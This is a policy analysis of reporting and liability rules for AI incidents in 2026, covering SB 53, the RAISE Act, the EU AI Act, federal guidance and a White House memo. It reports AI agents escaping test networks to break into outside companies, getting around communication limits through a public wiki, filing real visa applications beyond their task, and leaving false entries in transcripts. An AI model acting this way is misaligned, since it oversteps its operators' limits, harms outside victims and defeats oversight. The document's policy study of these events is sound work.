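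EPIC's *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* makes a related argument about privacy legislation, calling weak federal rules that override state laws "worse than no federal data privacy law at all". If Congress adopts a voluntary standard and stops states from enforcing their own laws, customers could end up with less protection than they have now. The working group includes industry members, so if a company's legal protection depended on following the group's practices, the industry would be helping to write the conditions for its own immunity. The bill bars members from votes that would directly and materially benefit their employers, but a general standard benefits the whole industry.

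Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee advanced the bill in November at a session that Democrats boycotted (Johnson, 2026, *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills*). Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless both chambers pass it before the new Congress convenes in January.

### Would companies become more careless?

EPIC's concern reflects an older argument that lawsuits make companies take security seriously. In 1974 an intruder raped the singer Connie Francis in her motel room, and she sued the motel chain over its inadequate locks and won. The law review article *Enhancing Cybersecurity* names the "Connie Francis effect" after her and quotes Jeffrey Dion as explaining that hotels switched to electronic locks because the locks cost less than the damages they might otherwise have to pay.

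In the numerical example, a break-in cost the company $7.2 million before the regulator's promise, because the company would stay silent, and costs $6 million after it. Suppose a security upgrade would reduce the annual chance of a break-in by 10 percentage points. The promise lowers the upgrade's expected savings from $720,000 a year to $600,000, so an upgrade that costs $650,000 a year is no longer worth buying.

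One reply is that companies have other reasons to prevent attacks. If the break-in also costs the company $20 million in repairs and lost business, the upgrade saves $2.72 million a year without the promise and $2.6 million with it, so the company would buy it either way. This argument works for operators but is much weaker for developers, because other people bear most of the damage from an unauthorized agent attack.

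Another reply is that the task force recommended much less than what EPIC says the bill would do. An agency's leniency does not stop private lawsuits or state enforcement, so most of the pressure EPIC wants to keep would remain. But companies would then still have much of their reason to stay silent.

Supporters of broader protection therefore want Congress to limit lawsuits too. Gus Coldebella, a former acting general counsel of the Department of Homeland Security, said an earlier Senate bill left companies with an "insurmountable disincentive" to share information, according to Lawfare's *Liability and the Cybersecurity Bill*. A CNN report carried by the Texas television station KVIA, about an earlier draft law on reporting breaches, said cybersecurity experts considered liability protection critical. Banks and utilities evidently agree. DiMolfetta reported that they asked Congress to extend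 the 2015 law's protections through 2035.

"Insurmountable" is too strong, because some companies share information and report attacks without full protection. Legal protection also doesn't guarantee that companies will share information. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through CISA's automated system fell 93% from 2020 to 2022. The 2015 law's protections were in force throughout, so the decline must have had other causes.

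A narrower way to limit lawsuits would be to extend the SAFETY Act of 2002, which limits the liability of companies that sell or use government-approved anti-terrorism technology. An opinion piece in The Hill proposes applying it to cyberattacks that the US government has formally blamed on a foreign state. This would protect companies from liability for attacks they could hardly be expected to stop, but it wouldn't cover victims of unauthorized agent attacks, which no state ordered.

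Bills in Mississippi and Florida would limit liability for organizations that follow recognized security standards, according to Stateside's *Mandates and Safe Harbors*. Ohio has had a law like this since 2018, so the Ohio bank may already have a defense against some lawsuits over stolen data. Such laws address part of EPIC's objection, because careless companies don't qualify. But a company can qualify without telling any authority about the attack, so these laws do little to encourage reporting.

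### How a company could abuse "good faith"

A company could use a vague promise of leniency to escape penalties while giving the government little in return. Most of the conditions below already exist in other programs.

| What a company might do | Condition that would prevent it | Where a similar condition exists |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent until a journalist calls, then report | The report must come before anyone else has found the attack | EPA policy |
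| Rarely check its logs, so that it never "knows" | The deadline runs from the day the company should have noticed | Aviation reporting |
| Report one small break-in and claim forgiveness for all its security failings | Leniency covers only the facts in the report | No-action letters |
| Leave the same gap open and report each new break-in | No leniency for a repeat within a set number of years | EPA policy |
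| Report the attack but leave the gap open | The company must close the gap by a fixed date | EPA policy |
| Delete or edit records | The company must keep the original logs and let officials inspect them | CISA's proposed rule under CIRCIA, for keeping the logs |
| Tell the government but not the victim | Leniency begins only once the victim knows | State breach laws require notice to affected people, but do not tie leniency to it |

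For developers, the most important conditions are checking logs and telling the victim. A deadline that ran from the day of discovery would have rewarded OpenAI for noticing the Medicare breach late. The furniture retailer, which never noticed the break-in, cannot change its passwords or warn its customers if the developer tells only an agency. There should be an exception when police need a short delay, but it should have an end date.

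Officials would also have to decide how to treat recklessness. A developer that switched off a model's safeguards and then failed to check whether the test network was sealed could deserve a penalty, even if it did not intend a break-in and reported promptly and in good faith. The EPA denies leniency for violations that caused serious actual harm, whatever the company intended. A similar rule would exclude the worst cases, but other companies most need to hear about those, so a reduced penalty might work better than no leniency at all.

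Each condition also makes a company less certain that it will qualify. In the numerical example, the company with a 0.3 chance of discovery would report if it could rely on the promise. If it thinks it has only a 50% chance of meeting the conditions, the expected cost of reporting rises from 6 to 8.5, which is more than the expected cost of staying silent. For reporting to cost less, the company would have to be at least 76% sure of qualifying. Agencies can reduce this uncertainty by using conditions that a lawyer can check the same day, such as "within 10 days" instead of "promptly", and by naming an official who will confirm in writing that a report qualifies.

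## Incident-reporting standards for AI developers

Leniency does little to help a developer that doesn't know what to report, to whom, or by when. In November 2026 the federal government had voluntary guidance on these questions but no finished standard. State and European laws set deadlines, but their definitions didn't cover most of that summer's break-ins.

### What is known about the national standard

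At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Michael reported progress on 12 November, but the White House does not appear to have published a draft of the standard, named the people writing it or listed the companies taking part. The six companies that signed the Accord are the obvious candidates, since they agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but it is unclear whether the Accord is connected to the task force's work.

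Stan's account of the scope includes jailbreaks, while the statement to Reuters referred to "safety incidents". A system that covers jailbreaks would include attacks that people ordered, such as a criminal tricking an agent into entering a hospital's network.

The standard would be voluntary without a new statute or rule. Michael's department buys AI models and could make incident reporting a condition of its contracts, but that would bind only the companies that want the Pentagon's business.

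### The October guidance

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, is the most detailed federal text on the subject. It came out on 16 October, the day after Michael got his assignment. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is part of the Commerce Department and houses the government's center for testing AI models. CISA helped write the text but had no visible part in the task force.

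*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) lists the document's ten voluntary practices by stage: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Before an incident, a developer should decide how to score its severity, run drills and open a channel for outsiders to report problems. The moderator of the German wiki could have used such a channel in June. During an incident, the developer should preserve evidence, shut down the activity and check its containment before restarting the agents. Senior executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). The last three practices are to coordinate with the affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

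The guidance also gives officials and companies a common term, "control incident," for when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker directed the agent, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target.

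| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A test model breaks into the furniture retailer's server | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents leave each other messages on a German wiki | Yes, if they got around limits on communication | Arguable |
| A Claude model files real visa applications | Yes | Probably not |
| A criminal uses Claude Code to steal data from 17 organizations | No, because a person ordered it | Yes |
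| A test network has an open internet connection, but an engineer closes it before any agent finds it | No, but it is a near miss | No |

A reporting rule limited to hacking would not cover the visa case. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Hoefer reports that the model filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and that the department processed none of them.

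The definition would also have settled the argument over the wiki episode, which OpenAI had classed as a research matter. Under the guidance, the company would only have to ask whether its agents had got around their limits in a significant way, regardless of what its researchers called the behavior.

"Significant" is still vague, and the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work. They also describe the term inconsistently. An NSA press release (2026) refers to actions "with real-world impacts", which might exclude an agent that never leaves its developer's network. The guidance is the better authority, and its definition would cover the agents that took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

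The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test agents. It may also apply to companies that use them, but it is not settled who is responsible for what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The remaining work includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Until that is done, the trucking company whose agent broke into a warehouse and the developer of that agent could each expect the other to report.

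### California's law and its requirement of death or injury

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident". Its definition has four categories:

- **Weights:** somebody steals, alters or gets unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this results in death or bodily injury.
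- **Catastrophe:** harm results from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

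The loss-of-control category requires death or injury. A California Assembly committee analysis includes the words "causing death or bodily injury", as does FindLaw's copy of the law's separate section on whistleblowers. If an agent took over every server at the Ohio bank but nobody was hurt, its developer would have nothing to report under this category. The analysis and the whistleblower section differ slightly on stolen weights, where the whistleblower section also counts damage to property.

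Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* includes a model "evading the control" of its developer among the dangers in the catastrophe category, but the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion still apply.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials concluded the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener has a point, because SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted without a user's request, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed similar wording in June 2025, but the governor then negotiated it down to California's definition. The Hugging Face attack might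 well have met the earlier wording.

After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

SB 53 could also make Michael's standard binding on developers that choose to follow it, even if it is voluntary at the federal level. According to the reporting section's text at CounselStack, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal document instead, but it violates California law if it fails to meet the federal standard.

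### The three laws compared

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois use essentially the same definition as SB 53 but shorten the deadline. Both laws take effect at the start of 2027. The EU's AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 explains how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

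| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The four categories above | Essentially the same | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment. The code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches |
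| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for imminent risks | An office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another suitable authority for imminent risks | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
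| Publication | Individual reports are exempt from public records requests; anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly state report from 2028 | No routine publication of reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

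The attorney general enforces the law in both states. IRMI notes that the RAISE Act does not let private citizens sue over violations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* adds that the final version lowered the fines and dropped a requirement for outside audits. A company that raises tens of billions of dollars would hardly notice a $1 million penalty, although it might care about the publicity. The EU can impose a fine large enough to affect a developer's decisions.

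### Would the Hugging Face attack have required a report?

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. The dates below count from that day, as if each rule had already been in force.

| Rule | Was a report required? | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, according to California officials | 4 August, if the deception category applied |
| RAISE Act | Probably not, for the same reasons | 23 July, if the deception category applied |
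| EU AI Act alone | Unclear | No fixed date |
| EU code of practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July |
| October guidance | The attack was a control incident, but the guidance is voluntary | No legal deadline |

The best argument that SB 53 required a report is that the false entries METR found in the agents' transcripts were deception. The benchmark tested hacking, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply. But the entries were only small experiments, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that they demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If OpenAI learned of them only during the August investigation, the 15-day reporting period would have started later.

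OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta write that it may not have had to, because the attack arguably caused none of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. A lawyer might still argue that breaking into users' accounts infringed their right to data protection, a fundamental right in EU law.

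Another difficulty is that most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers testing of this kind of model. The Act's text partly supports this view, since it generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market.

The AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient. Fischer and Presta write that the office opened an investigation, but this was probably an informal inquiry, because Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission was still planning to open formal investigations.

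Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the break-ins so far has clearly met the definition in the state laws. California must publish its first yearly summary by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Unless developers have reported more than the law requires, the summary could show few or no incidents for the year in which AI agents first broke into other companies' systems on a large scale. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say the law's main purpose is to generate evidence about AI risks, and urge California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

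### What a useful report would contain

The California and New York forms have the same four fields: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. That is enough to count incidents but not to help a victim find out what an intruder did. The EU code also includes the chain of events, the root cause and the developer's response.

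The table shows what a fuller report might look like if the developer in the furniture retailer's case filed one.

| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Break-in on 2 March, discovered on 23 March, retailer told on 24 March | Separates slow detection from slow disclosure |
| Instructions | Attack practice servers on a closed network | Shows whether a person ordered the attack |
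| Actions | Guessed a password and copied a customer list | Tells the retailer what to check |
| Traces | Internet addresses, times and account names | Lets officials match the report with one from the victim |
| Model | Unreleased, with some safeguards switched off | Shows whether customers have access to the same model |
| Records | Full logs, with a copy that the agent could not reach | Makes it harder for an agent or an employee to hide something |
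| Cause and repair | An engineer left a connection open; staff closed it and checked four similar networks | Lets other developers look for the same mistake |
| Still unknown | Whether the agent left itself a way back in | Lets the developer report before it has finished investigating |

The dates would have clarified the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected the July tip in late September and notified the police in early October, so most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about it.

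The last field addresses OpenAI's mistake with the Medicare portal. The company later apologized and, according to Fischer and Presta, admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before its internal investigation finished. Both state laws already let a developer amend its first report. A national standard could go further and require a short notice within days, followed by a full account.

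### Near misses, internal tests and smaller models

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the research institute GovAI, recommends that governments require developers to report near misses, for the same reasons as in aviation. The October guidance creates voluntary channels for reporting near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA.

The difficulty is the number of near misses. Johnson writes that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer. Near misses must be even more common. If a developer runs 50,000 agents in a test and one in a hundred comes close to escaping, that test produces 500 near misses. Government staff could not read 500 reports like the one above. A workable rule might require individual reports when only one safeguard was left between the agent and the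 internet, and monthly totals for other near misses.

GovAI also wants the rules to cover training, testing and internal use. This is hard to argue against, since so many of the summer's known break-ins happened during tests. Developers could reasonably object that a duty to report every result would discourage difficult tests, because testers are supposed to provoke bad behavior. The October definition largely avoids this problem, since a model that hacks a practice server as instructed has not caused a control incident.

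Who should report is less clear when an outside laboratory runs the test. Fischer and Presta write that Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and that Google waited almost two months to tell the public. A standard could require the laboratory to tell both the victim and the developer, so that neither the laboratory nor the developer could leave the reporting to the other.

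All these proposals focus on the biggest developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that this is too narrow. It cites a June experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one machine to the next. No developer monitors a model that runs on a stranger's computer, so the first report would have to come from a victim or a researcher. California's system accepts reports from the public, but its officials don't have to review them.

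### An alternative: disclosure before anything goes wrong

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a different kind of disclosure in October, which would require companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

Such disclosures would not depend on a developer noticing a break-in. If a company reported that thousands of agents were running its experiments with little human supervision, officials could ask about its monitoring before anything escaped. They could also learn which developers had the most opportunities for incidents, which would help them judge whether a company with no reports was careful or inattentive. But victims would not learn from these disclosures that an agent had been inside their networks, so the disclosures could supplement incident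 reports but not replace them. Companies would probably resist the proposal more strongly than incident reporting, because their methods for building new models are among their most valuable secrets.

### Secrecy and who reads the reports

Hoefer points out that plaintiffs and prosecutors could also use a candid report. Under SB 53, journalists cannot obtain a report through a public records request, but the law's reporting section has no equivalent of CIRCIA's ban on using reports as evidence in court. GovAI suggests testing a safe harbor for developers that report early and candidly.

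Too much secrecy would make incident reports less useful. GovAI notes that the EU does not require developers to share lessons from incidents with the rest of the industry. California's yearly summary will be anonymous, but there are so few large developers that readers may guess which company an entry describes, and officials may remove useful details to prevent that. Officials could instead publish the cause of each incident quickly and keep the company's name confidential for a fixed period. Either way, the victim should get the full account.

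In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, published on the day of the task force's November meeting, Healey (2026) argues that policymakers should tie reporting rules to their public purposes. The purpose of a developer's report largely determines who reads it. An official who has to warn a power company needs the report within hours and must know whom to call. Researchers looking for common causes can wait months but need technical detail. An investigator wants the names of the people who knew, but a developer will leave those out if it expects an investigator to read the report.

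The existing laws send reports to an emergency agency in California, a financial regulator in New York and a specialized AI office in Brussels. None of these offices would routinely receive the reports that American banks and power companies will send to CISA once CIRCIA's rule takes effect. California may forward a developer's report to the federal government but doesn't have to. If a stray model broke into a power company, the developer's report could stay in Sacramento while officials in Washington tried to identify the intruder. Michael's standard could prevent this by requiring that a copy of every developer's report go to CISA.

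## What regulators, Congress and states did after the meeting

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, four days after the task force discussed how companies could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. But on 7 December, the White House told regulators to look for ways to reduce the liability companies can face when they report attacks.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

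California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The allegation concerns how OpenAI ran its test. A case about late reporting would have been harder to bring because state officials had already concluded that SB 53, California's AI safety law, did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

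To show that the attack was foreseeable, the state could point to the warning signs OpenAI missed in late May and early July. OpenAI could reply that the people who saw these signs did not understand them.

Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's account and from METR's investigation, which depended on the company's cooperation. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that a shorter report is safer. Saying nothing would also have been risky for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already told law enforcement, and investigators might have traced the agents to the company.

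Federal leniency would not have prevented the suit, even if every federal agency had adopted the task force's recommendation by July and OpenAI had reported the attack within an hour.

Congress could pass a law that overrides claims brought under state law, but Trump cannot override them alone. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but judges would decide those challenges. A suit based on general negligence or unfair business practice rules would be harder to challenge than a law written specifically for AI.

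### The White House release of 25 November

On the evening before Thanksgiving, the White House published *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026). It describes the administration as "pursuing a coordinated, whole-of-government effort", which sounds more like a summary of existing work than an announcement. *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (Arcand, 2026) covers hiring at CISA and work by the national cyber director, the Justice Department, the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission.

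Little of this appears to be new. Arcand mentions Operation Winter SHIELD, a campaign of recommended defenses, but the FBI started it early in the year. The hiring is the part most likely to be new, although Trump's June order had already told the government's personnel office to recruit more cybersecurity specialists. CISA needed them after losing staff, in part to read incident reports.

The government also began helping small operators before the release. On 31 August the national cyber director and Texas officials launched Project Watershed 250, which tests the defenses of water utilities over six months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House launches water cybersecurity pilot in Texas* (2026). The White House had been developing the pilot for months, along with similar ones for other sectors, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026).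 CyberScoop reported that one of these is for rural hospitals in South Carolina. The Energy Department also pays for a program that helps publicly owned electric utilities assess their security, according to S&P Global.

Reporting attacks is not part of these programs, but they could still lead to more reports. Many water utilities lack the money and specialist staff that larger operators have, according to Axios. A failed test may show a utility that it would not have detected an intruder, which it would need to do before it could report one.

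The FBI launched a campaign called Countershift at the start of December. For 90 days, all 55 of its field offices will explain six changes in how attackers work and recommend one defense against each, according to Stan (2026), *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*. The campaign may encourage companies to call their local FBI office, although the 2015 sharing law protects them less when they do that than when they use the official channel.

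### What companies and the government told each other

The government does not appear to have published how many vulnerability reports Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led coordination group, handled that autumn or how many led to repairs. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the group sped up repairs or merely added a step.

Operators were also getting less information from the government's older services. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that CISA was issuing fewer alerts. He also said NIST now added context to only some of the vulnerabilities in its records, and he blamed lower budgets and staffing for both changes (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

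That context typically includes how severe a flaw is and which products contain it. Without it, the Ohio bank's staff have to work out for themselves whether a new flaw affects their payment software. AI models find flaws faster than people do, so the bank now has more of this work.

A few victims did speak publicly about AI. On 4 December, The Record reported that the American Bar Association blamed "AI-powered malicious activity" for an outage that had kept its website down for ten days. The association does not run critical infrastructure, and a broken website is hard to hide, so the case is weak evidence of whether a power company would voluntarily report a less visible intrusion.

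### The cryptography warning of 5 December

On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography lets a bank's website prove its identity and exchange messages that outsiders cannot read. The companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026).

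The companies told the US government about the discovery first. On 2 December, three days before the public announcement, the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to newer encryption methods. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that the US also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. Neither the companies nor the British agency saw an immediate threat to the public.

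The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. Naming an algorithm would have shown attackers where to look. But two companies had found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others with capable models could too. Secrecy therefore delays attackers, but nobody outside the companies knows for how long.

According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the research did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, but the fall is evidence only of what investors feared.

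#### What an operator could do with the notice

The Ohio bank would respond to an ordinary alert by updating the program named in it. This notice named no program, so on Monday 7 December the bank could only begin or speed up a general replacement. The one useful fact for the bank in the joint statement was that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. NIST published the first of these in 2024 to protect data against future quantum computers.

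The bank could start by listing where it uses older cryptography and asking its suppliers when they will support the new standards. It could turn on the new methods where its software already offers them, as many web services do. It should begin with information that must stay secret for years, because an intruder can record encrypted messages now and read them once there is a way to break the encryption.

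An electricity company would find this harder because its control equipment may stay in service for decades, and some manufacturers may never provide an update. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have large engineering staffs and knew what they had found, planned to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027.

The government was not ready to switch to quantum-proof encryption either, though it had known for years that it would have to. In June the White House budget office told agencies to replace vulnerable systems in phases and submit their plans (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*). In October the Government Accountability Office found that none of the 24 agencies it audited had fully adopted the practices it examined (FedScoop, 2026, *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says*).

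#### How far the case supports voluntary reporting

The two companies came forward without a legal duty, as the task force wanted. But they were reporting a vulnerability, which carries much less risk than admitting to a break-in. The case is good evidence that developers will share important weaknesses, but weak evidence that they will promptly report attacks by their own models.

There is no public sign that the companies used Gold Eagle, which sends each flaw to a program's maintainers. That process would have suited the discovery poorly because thousands of companies build the same algorithm into their products, and no single maintainer can replace it everywhere.

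The 2015 information-sharing law may have mattered more. Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors, and they must have exchanged at least some information to issue a joint statement. The law's antitrust exemption, which covers exchanges of information about vulnerabilities, was due to expire in six days.

The NSA also asked the main AI companies to pause research on breaking cryptography, according to 정, citing Bloomberg. A pause would reduce the chance that a method leaks or is stolen. But it would also stop those companies from finding new weaknesses before attackers do, and it would not apply to developers elsewhere.

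### The December instruction to regulators

In a memo on reporting cyber threats sent on Monday 7 December, the White House told agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting (quoted by Geller). Agencies were then to take any lawful and necessary steps to encourage companies to share information with the government and each other.

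According to 정, the review is meant to limit liability for people and companies that voluntarily report a weakness or an incident in order to repair or prevent damage. Stan writes that companies must still fix the vulnerabilities they report.

Jay Clayton, the task force's chair, called the memo "an unequivocal message to the owners and operators of our nation's critical infrastructure", according to The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector* (2026). But the memo is addressed to agencies, and operators gain nothing from it until an agency acts.

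#### Legal force

A president can use a memo to tell agencies how to use their existing powers, but not to give them new ones. Presidential memos also usually include a disclaimer that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court. If a regulator ignored the memo and fined the Ohio bank, the bank probably could not use the memo to overturn the fine.

It is less clear whether the memo applies to regulators that Congress made partly independent of the president, such as the SEC. Stan says it is addressed to "executive agencies", while Geller refers to regulatory agencies. Trump claimed authority over most independent regulators in a February 2025 executive order, which also covers the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks. The regulators' leaders are therefore likely to treat the memo as an instruction, whatever its wording.

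#### Deadlines

Accounts of the 12-month period differ. 정 reports that agencies must prepare their measures within 12 months, which would be by 7 December 2027. Stan reports that agencies are to spend the 12 months encouraging companies to share. The News International writes that the memo covers the next year and is a temporary fix in case Congress does not renew the 2015 law.

The order to review policies "immediately" suggests that the White House wanted some relief before the 12 months were up. No regulator appears to have announced a new policy by 8 December, but the memo was only a day old.

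#### What the memo adopts from the task force

| The task force's recommendation | The December memo |
|---|---|
| At least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that report voluntarily in good faith | Partly adopted: agencies look for ways to limit liability, but no account describes a guaranteed period of leniency |
| Clearer, less duplicative reporting requirements | Unclear: the review covers reporting policies, but no account mentions combining rules |
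| Stronger protection for operators from punitive action | Partly adopted: the relief is for people and companies generally, with no extra protection described for operators |
| More sharing between the government and companies | Adopted, along with sharing between companies |

Including individuals could help independent security researchers, who found several of the break-ins by OpenAI's agents. Researchers sometimes worry that a company will accuse them of hacking if they report a flaw. Since 2022, the Justice Department has directed prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, and other agencies could offer similar assurances.

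Like the recommendation, the memo leaves developers unsure whether they would get relief for reporting attacks by their own models, because no published account addresses the question.

### Congress and the expiring 2015 sharing law

The memo came four days before the 2015 information-sharing law was due to expire. On 1 November, 35 business groups had asked the leaders of the armed services committees to include a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill, Starks reported. The groups argued that AI systems could now exploit a weakness almost as soon as somebody found it. Electric utilities backed the campaign, according to *Electric utilities join industries urging renewal of cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026).

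The House version of the defense bill included the renewal, but the Senate version did not. Senator Rand Paul still insisted on his amendment about government pressure on social media companies, which he told Roll Call he had been offering "for over two years". Senator Gary Peters, the committee's top Democrat, called Paul "the impediment".

On 8 December the House introduced a bill to fund the government through 19 March 2027 and extend the sharing law again. The Senate was still negotiating a larger year-end package, Matishak reported. Congress had three days to prevent a shutdown and a third lapse of the law.

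#### The first day of a lapse

If Congress missed the deadline, Saturday 12 December would be the first full day without the law. The table shows what would change for information companies share from then on, and how far the agencies receiving the December memo could make up for the loss.

| Protection | On 12 December | Could agencies replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Courts must dismiss lawsuits over sharing | Gone | No |
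| Exemption from federal antitrust law | Gone | Partly: the Justice Department and the FTC could promise not to sue, but private companies still could |
| Explicit permission to monitor networks | Gone; companies rely on exceptions in older laws | Partly: prosecutors could hold back, but customers and employees could sue |
| Limits on regulators' use of shared indicators | Gone | Yes for federal regulators, no for states |
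| Special exemption from freedom-of-information requests | Gone | Partly: agencies could still withhold some confidential business information |

The Ohio bank's computers would keep sending suspicious addresses to other banks until someone turned the sharing off, and the bank's lawyers would have to decide over the weekend whether to stop it. The bank would still have to notify its federal regulator of a serious disruption, because that rule does not depend on the 2015 law.

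During the first lapse, Peters had sponsored a bill that would have restored the protections retroactively. Retroactive protection would help a bank that kept sharing information, but on Saturday morning the bank's lawyers could not rely on it.

Past experience suggests a short lapse would do limited damage. Daniel told Roll Call in October that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. But his members had already joined a sharing group, so they are probably more committed to sharing than most companies. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. That effect would not show up in the statistics as a drop in sharing.

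Daniel wanted a medium-term renewal first, to give Congress time to update the law for AI. He thought the existing definitions covered much of what companies need to share about AI, but he wanted to add terms such as "distillation attack," which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs without permission.

A long-term renewal looked more likely in 2027. Democrats won the Senate in November, and Matishak expects Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire to replace Paul as committee chair. Hassan co-sponsored Peters's original bill, which would extend the law through fiscal 2035 without changes.

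### Democrats' plans for AI bills

Democrats also won the House and will control both chambers from January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), considers strong AI legislation much more likely now, though it would still need Trump's signature.

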